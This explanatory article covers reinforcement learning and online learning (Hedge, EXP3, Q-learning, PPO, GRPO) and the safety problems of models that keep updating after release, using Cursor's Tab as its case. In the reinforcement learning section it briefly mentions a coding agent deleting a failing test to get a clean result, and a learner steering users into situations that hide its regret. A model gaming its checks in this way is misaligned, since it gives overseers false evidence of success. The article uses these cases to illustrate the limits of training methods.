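# Reinforcement learning, evolutionary algorithms and online learning: how each adapts from feedback, and what continual updating means for safety

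## What it means for a system to keep learning after release

Reinforcement learning, evolutionary algorithms and online learning are three families of methods for changing a computer system's behaviour in response to feedback. In all three, the system acts, its surroundings return some kind of score, an algorithm uses the score to change the system, and the changed system acts again. Developers of AI models have usually run this loop before release and then stopped it. If it keeps running on data from real use, the system that people rely on becomes different from the one its developers tested, which causes most of the safety problems with such systems.

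Tab, the code-completion model in the programming editor Cursor, is a working example. Whenever a programmer types or moves the cursor, the model predicts the next edit and may suggest it, and the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the model learns from these responses. An accepted suggestion earns a positive reward, a rejected one earns a negative reward, and showing nothing earns zero. Training makes the kinds of suggestions people accepted more likely, and the updated model goes back into the editor to collect more responses. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so there is plenty of feedback. The model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

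### The basic terms

Training adjusts the model's parameters (also called weights), which are the stored numbers that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. The parameters determine the policy, the rule by which the system chooses an action in a given situation. Policies are usually probabilistic. For example, given a state of the code, Tab's policy assigns a probability to each possible suggestion and to making no suggestion.

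The score is called reward in reinforcement learning and fitness in evolutionary computation, where the aim is to raise it, and loss in online learning, where the aim is to lower it. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's parameters saved at one moment. Developers test and compare checkpoints, and go back to an old one when a new one performs poorly.

Comparing two checkpoints number by number tells a developer little about how differently they behave. It is more useful to compare the probabilities that the two versions give to the same outputs, and the standard measure for that is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a new version P and an old version Q it is

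KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

where the sum runs over all possible outputs x, and the natural logarithm gives a result in units called nats. Suppose a model has only two possible responses to a risky request. The old version refuses with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1; after some updates the figures are 0.7 and 0.3. The divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1), which comes to −0.176 + 0.330, or about 0.154 nats. Two identical versions give zero. Swapping P and Q in this example gives 0.116, so one has to state which version comes first. Nor does the number show whether a change was welcome: starting from even odds, a move to 70% refusals and a move to 30% refusals both come to 0.082 nats.

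Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. It happens because the new training alters the same weights that hold the old abilities. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a comparison of updating methods, uses a simple measure of it. The experimenters train a model on K tasks in a fixed order. They record its accuracy on task k straight after that task's training, R(k,k), and again after the last task, R(K,k), and they average the differences over the earlier tasks:

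backward transfer = [1/(K−1)] · Σ ( R(K,k) − R(k,k) ), for k from 1 to K−1

Negative backward transfer means forgetting. A model that scores 80% on one task and falls to 55% on it after learning another has a backward transfer of −25 percentage points. Sources disagree about how hard forgetting is to overcome. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes it as just as inevitable in today's large language models (the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) as in the toy networks where researchers first saw it over 35 years ago. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls it "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He has just co-founded a lab to build continually learning agents, so he has a stake in the answer.

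Validation means testing whether a particular version of a system meets its requirements. Assurance is the evidence and argument that the system is acceptably safe in use, and that it remains so. If developers test a checkpoint on Monday and its parameters change on Tuesday, the test validates only Monday's version. For assurance, the developers need further reason to believe that Tuesday's version still meets the requirements.

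### Context, memory and parameters

A chatbot that greets a returning user by name has adapted in some sense, though its parameters may not have changed since release. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) classifies such cases by where the system stores the adaptation. It treats each output as a random draw from a distribution p(· | z, x), where x is the input and z is the system's internal state, meaning everything it carries over from its past. In a frozen system z never changes, so the same question has the same distribution of possible answers no matter who asks it or when.

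A system's internal state can change in its current context, in an external memory or in its parameters. The current context is the text available to a language model during one session, so a correction made early in a conversation affects later replies until the session ends. An external memory consists of notes, files or a database that the system writes to and consults in later sessions, as ChatGPT and Claude do when they recall earlier chats. Changes to the parameters also persist across sessions, but they leave no separate record that people can read.

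A developer can delete a harmful document from a system's memory, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that there is no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from its weights. Weight updates may apply to a single user's copy or to a central model that serves everybody. If the model is central, a harmful pattern learned from some users affects all of them.

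Some designs fall between the categories. According to Transformer, Google's Titans architecture keeps the main model frozen and attaches a small memory module that changes its own weights in real time whenever the input is surprising. One of the methods in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* alters weights while it processes an input, then resets them before the next, so the changes don't accumulate.

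Continual updating here means repeated changes to a system's parameters that accumulate after release and are driven by data from its use. This definition is slightly wider than the parameter level in Pacchiardi and colleagues' scheme, which excludes new versions that a provider chooses to release. A provider who trains on the morning's user reactions and releases the result that afternoon raises much the same safety questions as a system that updates itself, so this definition includes that case.

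### Three rhythms of change

Most developers update a model by occasionally releasing a retrained version. They train the model, freeze its weights, evaluate the frozen model and deploy it. User feedback then goes into a later version, which passes through the same steps. Jain put the usual interval at a few months. GitHub Copilot's code-completion model, a rival to Cursor's, is one example. In *The road to better completions*, GitHub announced a new custom model, shaped partly by developers' feedback, with a 12% higher acceptance rate.

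Frequent gated checkpoints cut the interval between releases to hours. The gate is a set of checks that an updated version must pass before it replaces the current one. Cursor has worked this way with Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they could ship an improved checkpoint as often as every five hours. The model stays fixed for every user between releases, so it could be tested, but testers may have only a few hours before it is replaced.

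A system that updates after every interaction leaves no time to review it between updates. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates this with an imaginary assistant called CodeBot, whose weights change whenever a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. No version of CodeBot lasts long enough for anyone to approve it in advance, and evaluations of it go out of date as it learns. The mathematical theory of online learning also assumes an update after each interaction.

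The word "online" causes confusion here because it has several meanings. In online learning, it means the learner updates after every observation. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* uses it to distinguish reinforcement learning from supervised training on ready-made examples. At Cursor, it means the feedback comes from live users, though Cursor still releases updates in batches. Jain said it takes one and a half to two hours to roll out a Tab checkpoint and collect data for the next step.

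That pace is a compromise between fresh data and large batches. The training method calls for on-policy data, meaning data produced by the same version of the policy that is being trained, and every update makes the existing data slightly stale, which is a reason to move quickly. But individual users' reactions are a noisy signal, and Jackson and colleagues needed large batches of them to see any progress, so a model updated after every keystroke would mostly respond to noise. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a recipe for an open-source version of the same loop, the updated model goes straight back to the coding assistant to gather fresh feedback, but it enters production only if an A/B test, which compares the old and new versions side by side, shows that the new one has a higher acceptance rate.

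### Deployed systems in late 2026

The best-known general-purpose models do not update their weights from conversations with users. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative described these weights as fixed between releases, but noted that outsiders have little means of knowing how often developers change them. Later in the year, Pacchiardi and colleagues still classed weight changes after deployment as a research topic. According to Transformer, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas had predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026, but on 2 December, Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) reported that the reasoning models businesses use do not learn continuously and need the same guidance repeatedly.

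Leading developers' talk of "self-improvement" can wrongly suggest that released models keep learning. In November 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, credited self-improvement with the recent jump in his company's models. He meant that existing models help to build their successors, as Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. Google had released four versions of its Gemini model in recent months, so new versions were coming out faster but were still separate releases.

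Updating from use has gone furthest in narrower products. Cursor is the clearest case. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and renamed the editor Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). The release intervals for Tab and Composer date from before the sale. Other companies sell this kind of updating as a service. Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, lets customers take an open-source model, connect it to their own applications and retrain it automatically on feedback about its work. In November 2026, Inc. Russia named the legal AI company Harvey and the chipmaker Nvidia among Trajectory's customers, and reported that its founders insist that humans keep control of the process. Microsoft added something similar that month to Foundry, its platform for building business AI. Dotson's *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models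 and updates to agentic AI* (2026) reports that customers can apply reinforcement learning to supported models using their own organisation's data, and that each improvement becomes the baseline for the next round of tests.

A larger group of products and research projects adapts without changing the main model. Devotion AI Labs, described in Tech.eu's article, puts a separate model in front of a large one. The separate model learns how a company works and rewrites the prompts, or instructions, before the large model receives them. Google and Microsoft researchers are turning records of past tasks into material for later ones, and Microsoft calls its version procedural memory. Shivam notes in *AI agents are turning past work into test beds and reusable knowledge* that this doesn't require changing the underlying model.

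### Whether to update at all

The most obvious reason to update a system after release is that the world changes. A coding assistant trained in January has no information about a software library released in March. Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed argue more generally that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's model of it will always be approximate and need constant revision. They call this the big world hypothesis. Updating can also adapt a system to its particular users. A frozen assistant will repeat a mistake on the same team's code even after a hundred corrections, unless somebody writes the correction into its context or memory.

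According to Transformer, the standard way to refresh a model is to retrain it on everything it already learned plus the new material, which is slow and expensive. In some settings this is hardly possible. In manufacturing, for example, machines produce too much sensor data for a manufacturer to keep it all and retrain repeatedly. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used five years of maintenance data from the engineering company Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. Methods that learned each new configuration while preserving performance on the old ones cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, including ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration.

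In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that it is wasteful for models not to learn from use. By his figures, 30 to 50% of an AI laboratory's computing power goes to serving users, and the models learn nothing from it, even though they work on organisations' real problems only when in use. Laboratories can't reproduce much of that experience, because nobody can rerun a court case or an election a thousand times to find out which move won it.

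Patel also sets out the opposing view that long contexts will make weight updates unnecessary. New employees often take six months to become useful, and a model that could hold six months of work in its context would have the same experience without changing its weights. Several models already accept one to two million tokens (word fragments) at a time, and the researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Transformer, thinks further scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning "for free". Patel doubts this because performance tends to fall at long context lengths, and because a store of raw experience that grows with every user becomes unmanageable, whereas training compresses experience and so helps a model generalise. His objection seems stronger against pooling lessons from millions of users than against remembering six months of one user's work.

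Experiments give some support to each side. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* adapted Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to tool use, financial questions and biology in turn. A method that only rewrote the prompt raised the financial score by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage, so leaving the weights unchanged did not prevent forgetting. The only method to finish at or above its starting level on all three trained the weights while keeping the model close to its own previous outputs. Such conservative training struggled to replace outdated facts. Reinforcement learning adapted best on that task but was sensitive to noise in the reward. These results come from a model with eight billion parameters, while people who bet on long contexts have much larger models in mind.

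To test how well an existing model can learn new facts, researchers at Georgia Tech invented news events for 2030 to 2035, which could not have been in any model's training data. They built a method called Synapse that trains the model on synthetic articles, questions and answers about these events. With Llama 3.1, Synapse reached 73.67% accuracy, against 63.32% for one of the best alternatives, and its advantage was largest on questions that required connecting several events. Inc. Russia reported that looking up the answer in an external database still worked better for exact figures, such as the wind speed of a fictional hurricane.

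## Online learning: updating after every observation

The mathematical theory of learning from feedback is most complete for systems that update after every interaction. Online learning theory studies a learner that must act before it knows the consequences and then adjusts. Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) describes every round t, from 1 to T, in the same way:

1. The learner outputs a choice x_t from a set of permitted choices.
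2. It pays a loss ℓ_t(x_t).
3. It receives some feedback about the loss function ℓ_t and updates.

A guessing game is a simple example. In each round, an opponent picks a secret number between 0 and 1, the learner guesses it, and the opponent reveals it. The learner's loss for the round is the square of its error. There is no separate training phase, so every error adds to the learner's total loss.

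### Regret

A total loss of 500 might be excellent on a hard sequence of rounds and terrible on an easy one. Regret therefore compares the learner's total with what a fixed choice u would have lost over the same rounds:

Regret_T(u) = Σ ℓ_t(x_t) − Σ ℓ_t(u), for t from 1 to T

"Regret" on its own means regret against the best fixed choice in hindsight, the u with the lowest total, which is known only when the game ends. A good algorithm keeps regret growing more slowly than T, so average regret per round shrinks towards zero. In the guessing game, the learner can guess the average of all past numbers. Orabona proves that its regret is at most 4 + 4 ln T, or about 41 after 10,000 rounds, however the opponent picks the numbers.

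Guarantees in ordinary machine learning usually assume that past and future data are independent draws from the same fixed source. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives an example where acting on predictions breaks this assumption. A network operator predicts congestion on a link from past data and reroutes traffic accordingly, which makes the predictions wrong.

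A regret bound doesn't need the assumption, because the learner and the fixed choice are judged on the same sequence of losses. If the sequence is erratic, the best fixed choice does badly too, and regret measures only the gap between their losses. The bound holds for every possible sequence, including one that an opponent designs to make the learner fail. Researchers therefore call whatever produces the losses "the adversary", even when it is a natural process such as the weather.

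### Choosing among options with Hedge

Suppose a code editor has three models, A, B and C, and must pick one for each suggestion. Afterwards it compares all three models' predictions with what the programmer typed and gives each model a loss of 0 if it was right and 1 if it was wrong.

No deterministic rule can guarantee low regret here. An adversary that knows the rule can give a loss of 1 to whichever model the rule is about to pick and 0 to the others. After T rounds the learner has lost T, while the best model has lost at most T/2. To guarantee low regret, the learner has to choose at random, and the adversary has to fix the losses before it sees which model the learner picked.

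Hedge, also known as exponential weights, is the standard algorithm for this problem. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, introduced it with the story of a gambler who is tired of losing on horses. He divides his stake among his friends according to how well each has been doing, and hopes to finish close to where the luckiest friend alone would have taken him. With N options, Hedge works as follows:

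1. Give every option a weight of 1.
2. Choose each option with a probability equal to its share of the total weight.
3. Observe the loss of every option, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Multiply each option's weight by exp(−η × its loss), then return to step 2.

The learning rate η sets how sharply the algorithm reacts to a loss. The same multiplicative rule also appears in models of natural selection. With η = 0.693, a loss of 1 halves an option's weight, and three rounds in the code editor might go like this:

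| Round | Probabilities of A, B, C | Losses of A, B, C | Learner's expected loss | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.667 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 | 1, 0.5, 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.571, 0.286, 0.143 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.571 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 |

The learner's expected total loss is 1.488. A and B have each lost 1, so the regret is 0.488. In round 4, Hedge would choose A and B with probability 0.4 each and C with probability 0.2.

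The proof of the regret bound tracks the total weight, which starts at N. In each round the total shrinks at least by a factor of exp(−η × the learner's expected loss + η²/8). But it can never fall below the weight of the best option, which is exp(−η × that option's total loss). Putting the two facts together and taking logarithms gives

Regret ≤ ln N / η + ηT/8

A larger η reduces the first term, which comes from starting without knowing which option is best, but increases the second, which comes from overreacting to individual rounds. The two terms are equal when η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives a bound of √(T ln N / 2), as restated in *MetaCURL* (2024).

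For 10 options and 10,000 rounds, the bound is √(10,000 × ln 10 / 2), or about 107, which is roughly 0.011 a round. Freund and Schapire's original analysis gives about 217 for the same case, and later work halved it. The bound grows slowly with the number of options, rising only to 186 with 1,000 options.

The starting weights need not be equal. Freund and Schapire point out that unequal weights can express a prior opinion about which options will do well. Suppose a developer has thoroughly tested one of the ten models and gives it 90% of the initial weight. With the same η, the bound on regret against that model falls from 107 to about 56, while the bound against each of the others rises to about 159.

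### Online gradient descent

Often the learner has to set continuous numbers, such as the coefficients of a formula that predicts tomorrow's share price, rather than weigh a list of options. The obvious strategy, using whichever setting would have done best so far, works in the guessing game but can fail badly elsewhere. In one of Orabona's examples, the learner picks a number x between −1 and 1 and loses z·x, where z is −0.5 in the first round and then alternates between 1 and −1. The setting that did best in past rounds is always the worst for the next one, so the learner loses 1 in every round after the first. Always picking 0 would lose nothing.

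Online gradient descent avoids this by moving only a small step each time. After round t it computes the gradient g_t, the direction in which the loss rises fastest at the current setting, and steps the other way:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t − η g_t )

Π denotes projection, which moves the result to the nearest permitted point if the step leaves the permitted set. If the permitted set has diameter D and no gradient is longer than L, Orabona shows that regret is at most D²/(2η) + ηL²T/2. Choosing η = D/(L√T) makes this bound DL√T. In the alternating example, D is 2 and L is 1, so the bound for 10,000 rounds is 200. Starting from 0, the algorithm stays between −0.01 and 0.01 and loses about 100 in total, while the obvious strategy loses nearly 10,000.

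The proof works because whenever the learner's loss is higher than the comparator's, the update tends to move the learner closer to the comparator, and the distance between them is limited. This requires the loss to be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so the √T bound does not directly cover a model such as Cursor's Tab. Hedge's guarantee still holds when it chooses among several fixed networks, because Hedge needs only the networks' losses.

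Good results on test data cannot replace a proof in online learning. Orabona warns that fixed datasets are not adversarial, and gives the example of Adam, a popular method for training neural networks that fails on particular sequences of losses.

### When the learner sees only the chosen option's loss

The code editor could score all three models because it had access to what the programmer typed. If its only feedback is whether the programmer accepted the suggestion on the screen, it can't score the other two. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandit", a slot machine whose payout you see only if you play it. Feedback can also depend on the choice in less obvious ways. The foreword to Orabona's book mentions a spam filter that gets user feedback only on the emails it lets through.

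With bandit feedback, the learner has to explore, which means sometimes choosing options that currently look worse. Suppose the editor always used the model with the lowest average loss so far. If the best model happened to fail on its first request, the editor might never use it again, and so never find out that the failure was unusual.

EXP3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation", adapts Hedge to this setting by estimating the missing losses. If it chose an option with probability p and observed a loss g, it records g/p for that option and 0 for the others, then updates the weights as Hedge does. For example, if a model has a 20% chance of being chosen and its loss is 1, its estimate is 5 when it is chosen and 0 otherwise. The average estimate is therefore 0.2 × 5 = 1, the true loss.

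A loss also lowers only the chosen option's weight, which raises the chance of trying the others. The drawback is noise, because a single loss of 1 counts as 100 if the option had a 1% chance of being chosen.

EXP3's expected regret is at most √(2TN ln N) for losses between 0 and 1. With 10 options and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 679, compared with 107 for Hedge. EXP3's bound is larger by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, because it sees only the loss of the option it chose, and by another factor of 2 because its analysis is looser. In a released product, exploration means giving users choices that the evidence so far suggests are worse, though some bandit algorithms limit how far performance may fall below an established baseline.

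### Drifting conditions

The best fixed choice is a weak standard when the world changes. Suppose model A is right in each of the first 5,000 rounds and wrong in each of the next 5,000, perhaps because programmers have moved to a new library, while model B does the reverse. Either model alone loses 5,000. Hedge soon puts almost all its weight on A and keeps it there nearly to the end, because B's total loss stays above A's until the last round. Hedge therefore also loses about 5,000, so its regret is close to zero even though it was wrong in almost every round of the second half.

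Theorists address this by comparing the learner with a sequence of choices that may switch a limited number of times. In this example, one switch reduces the comparator's loss to zero. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) gives algorithms whose regret against a comparator with C switches grows roughly as √((C+1)T), apart from logarithmic factors. A common technique is to return a little weight to every option after each round, so that no option's weight falls too low to recover.

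The guarantee weakens as conditions change faster. If the comparator may switch in every round, (C+1)T becomes T², whose square root, T, is no better than the trivial limit on the learner's total loss. A learner can track changing conditions only if they stay roughly stable for long enough to provide evidence.

### Where the guarantee stops

Regret bounds are unusually strong because they hold for any data, but they fall well short of a safety guarantee, partly because they limit total regret without limiting the harm in any single round. A regret of 107 over 10,000 rounds could come from tiny losses spread evenly or from 107 complete failures in quick succession.

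The bound also grows with the size of the largest possible loss. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates the Hedge bound for losses of up to L as ln N / η + ηTL²/8. With the best η, this is L times the earlier figure. If a useless suggestion counts as a loss of 1 and a leaked password as 1,000, the bound is about 107,000, which allows about 107 more leaks than the best model would have caused. A developer who could not tolerate even one leak would need some other protection.

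Regret also measures the learner only against the available choices. If all ten models write insecure code, a learner with zero regret writes code about as insecure as the best model's. The best model here is the one with the lowest recorded loss. If the editor records only whether programmers accept its suggestions, a learner with low regret gets about as many acceptances as the most accepted model, whether or not the code is secure. Hostile users can also distort the record.

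The least obvious limit of regret is that it ignores how earlier choices may change later losses. It compares the learner's loss in each round with the loss another choice would have brought in that same round. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that ordinary regret loses much of its meaning when losses depend on earlier choices. Regret then compares the learner with someone who plays a different sequence while the world keeps reacting to the learner's moves, which could never happen. A regret bound may still hold, but it no longer measures how much better the learner would have done by choosing differently.

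They propose policy regret instead. Write f_t(x_1, …, x_t) for the loss in round t after the whole history of choices. Policy regret is

E[ Σ f_t(X_1, …, X_t) ] − min over y of Σ f_t(y, …, y)

where E is the average over the learner's random choices X. The second sum is what the learner would have lost by playing y from the start, including the world's different reactions. If past choices do not affect the losses, policy regret equals ordinary regret.

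Their proof that policy regret can be large when ordinary regret is zero uses a single irreversible mistake. If the learner's first action is y, which it takes with probability p, every later loss is 1 whatever it does next. After any other first action, every later loss is 0. Ordinary regret is zero in both cases because all the options within a round have the same loss. Policy regret over T rounds is about pT. With ten equally likely first actions and 10,000 rounds, that is an expected loss of about 1,000 that ordinary regret does not measure.

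An adversary can build such a trap for any learner, so no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret in general. An algorithm can also keep its ordinary regret low by creating situations where every option is equally bad. In the code editor, a model might lead programmers into a tangled style that all the models then handle poorly.

Arora and colleagues do obtain a guarantee when losses depend only on the current choice and the m choices before it. Their method holds each choice fixed for a batch of rounds and gives the algorithm only the batch's average loss. Choices from earlier batches stop affecting the loss after the first m rounds, so the remaining rounds reflect only the current choice. Cursor similarly keeps a checkpoint fixed for hours, although the reason it gave for using large batches was noisy feedback.

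The resulting bound is much weaker. For EXP3 with batches, its main term is (m+1)(7N ln N)^{1/3} T^{2/3}. With 10 options and a memory of one round, this is about 5,050 over 10,000 rounds, roughly half the largest possible loss. Over a million rounds, it is about 0.11 per round. Even this bound assumes that every mistake eventually stops affecting later losses. Reinforcement learning instead includes the way actions change later situations in its model of the problem.

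## Reinforcement learning: learning which actions lead to reward

In reinforcement learning, each action earns a reward and also affects the situation the learner faces next. A coding agent that deletes a failing test gets a clean result immediately but has less reliable tests for the rest of the job. The reward for a good decision may also arrive dozens of decisions later, so the learner has to work out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and it is the main problem that reinforcement learning adds to online learning.

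### The Markov decision process

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of:

- a set of states s, the situations the learner can be in;
- a set of actions a;
- transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), the chance of each next state s′ after action a in state s;
- a reward function R(s, a), the average reward for taking action a in state s.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on the path that led there. A designer can usually satisfy this by including the relevant history in the state. But learners often observe only part of the state. Tab, for example, has access to a programmer's code but not to the programmer's plans for it.

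The learner tries to maximise its return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the learner prefers the quicker route. With γ = 0.95, the learner in effect plans about 20 steps ahead, which is two seconds for a controller that acts ten times a second. The choice of γ matters for safety because harm far beyond that horizon hardly affects the return. At γ = 0.95, a penalty of 100 received 200 steps later lowers the return by less than 0.004.

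If actions have no effect on the next state, the MDP reduces to a contextual bandit, which is a bandit problem with some information about each round. A typical example is choosing an advertisement for a web page. When actions do affect the next state, the return can include the later losses from an irreversible mistake, which ordinary regret leaves out. With γ = 0.99, an action that causes a loss of 1 at every later step lowers the return by 99.

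### Learning values with Q-learning

One way to solve an MDP is to estimate the return from each action and then choose the action with the highest estimate. Q(s, a) stands for the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Q-learning starts with arbitrary estimates and corrects one of them after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

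Here r is the reward the learner has just received, and the maximum over all actions a′ is the best return it currently expects from the next state. Together they form a new estimate, and the bracket is the gap between this and the old estimate. The learning rate η sets how much of that gap to close.

The survey illustrates this with three squares in a row and an exit at each end. Only the exit beyond square 3 pays a reward, which is 1. All estimates start at zero, with γ = 0.9 and η = 1. In the first episode the learner wanders about and happens to leave by the paying exit, so its estimate for moving that way from square 3 becomes 1. In the second episode it moves from square 2 to square 3. It gets no reward for this, but the update gives

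0 + 1 × [ 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 ] = 0.9

In the third episode, the estimate for moving from square 1 to square 2 becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The value of the exit has now spread back to the start, so the learner can choose the right move from every square.

Q-learning is an off-policy method, which means it can learn from steps that another policy took, including those logged by an older version of the system. With a separate table entry for every state and action, its estimates provably converge to the right values if the learner keeps trying every action in every state forever and the learning rate shrinks in a suitable way. After release, trying every action would include disastrous ones, and shrinking the learning rate would make the system less and less able to adapt.

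No table could hold every possible program or screen image, so modern versions use a neural network to estimate Q. The best known, the deep Q-network (DQN), learned to beat humans at various Atari video games.

### Policy gradients

The other main route adjusts the policy's parameters directly, and developers of language models mostly use this one. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts it with training on ready-made examples: the model learns which kinds of response are better or worse, whereas an example gives it one particular response to imitate. The basic formula is

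∇J(θ) = E[ Σ_t A_t · ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) ]

J(θ) is the expected return of a policy with parameters θ, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to change the parameters to make that action more likely. The advantage A is the action's expected return minus the policy's average return from the same state. The update raises an action's probability if its advantage is positive and lowers it if its advantage is negative.

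Subtracting the average reward makes learning much less noisy. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often and they earn 10 and 11. If the update used these rewards directly, it would push both answers up, and a batch that happened to contain more of the worse answer could make that answer more likely. Subtracting the average of 10.5 gives −0.5 and +0.5, so the update pushes the worse answer down and the better one up. Lambert shows that this leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

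The formula also needs no model of the environment. The probability of a sequence of states and actions is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms disappear from the gradient because they don't depend on θ. Cursor can therefore learn from a record of how programmers responded to suggestions without modeling why they accept them.

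However, the record must be on-policy, because E in the formula is an average over the current policy's actions. Large systems still use slightly stale data to avoid leaving expensive chips idle. Lambert notes that even with identical parameters, the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can assign slightly different probabilities to the same words.

### How PPO and GRPO limit each step

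Developers would like to take several training steps on each batch, since data is costly. But Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that doing this with the basic method often produced "destructively large policy updates". Their method, PPO, compares the new policy with the one that collected the data, using the ratio ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s). It maximises the average of

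min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) · A )

where "clip" means that any ratio outside the range counts as the nearest end of it. With ε = 0.2, take an action that the old policy chose with probability 0.10. If its advantage is positive, the objective improves as the probability rises to 0.12 and then stops improving. If its advantage is negative, the objective stops improving once the probability has fallen to 0.08. The minimum ensures that clipping never hides a change in the wrong direction, so if a bad action has become more likely, the full correction still applies.

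Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without clipping or any other limit, the average was −0.39, because training on one task left the policy far worse than random. Penalizing the KL divergence between the old and new policies scored up to 0.74.

PPO's limit applies to each batch separately, so small permitted changes can add up. An action that starts with a probability of 1% and rises by a factor of 1.2 in each update reaches about 9% after 12 updates, which would take a day if a developer released an update every two hours. The limit isn't strict within a batch either, because the same parameters affect many actions, and an update that targets one action can push another past its clipping range.

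PPO usually needs a second network to estimate the average return from each state, and for a language model this network is itself a large language model. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without it by comparing several answers to the same prompt:

1. The current model generates a group of G answers to one prompt.
2. A reward model or an automatic checker gives each answer a reward r_i.
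3. The algorithm turns each reward into a relative score, A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. It updates the model with PPO's clipped objective, using A_i as the advantage of every token in answer i, and subtracts a penalty for KL divergence from a reference model.

For a group of eight answers that earn 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, the scores are:

| Correct answers in the group | Score of each correct answer | Score of each wrong answer |
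|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success is therefore strongly reinforced. When all the answers earn the same reward, the group gives no signal. *OR Else* (2026) notes that implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero in this case. Some researchers object to dividing by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always gets right or wrong. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division. Lambert points out that omitting it weakens the signal from hard problems that only one or two attempts solve, which may be the most useful to learn from.

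The KL penalty can limit drift over many batches, which clipping can't do, but only while the reference model stays the same. *DeepSeekMath* describes an iterative version of GRPO in which the current model becomes the new reference at the start of each round, so the model can still drift far from the original over several rounds. According to Lambert, many developers who train models to reason switch the penalty off.

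### Cursor's Tab model

Tab has to decide whether to show a suggestion as well as what to suggest. In the simplified version of the reward that Jain sets out, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

So showing a suggestion has a positive expected reward only when p is above 25%. At p = 0.4 the expected reward is 0.15, and at p = 0.1 it is −0.15. The model is not given p or the 25% threshold, which follows from the two reward values. The reward used in practice is more complicated because it also accounts for a suggestion's size and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

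Cursor preferred to change the model so that it produced fewer bad suggestions, rather than add a separate filter to hide them. According to Jain, GitHub Copilot had such a filter in 2022 that scored each suggestion using 11 features, such as the programming language and the user's last response, and hid any that scored below 15%.

If the 21% drop in suggestions and the 28% rise in the acceptance rate are both relative changes on similar traffic, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but were interrupted by fewer unwanted ones.

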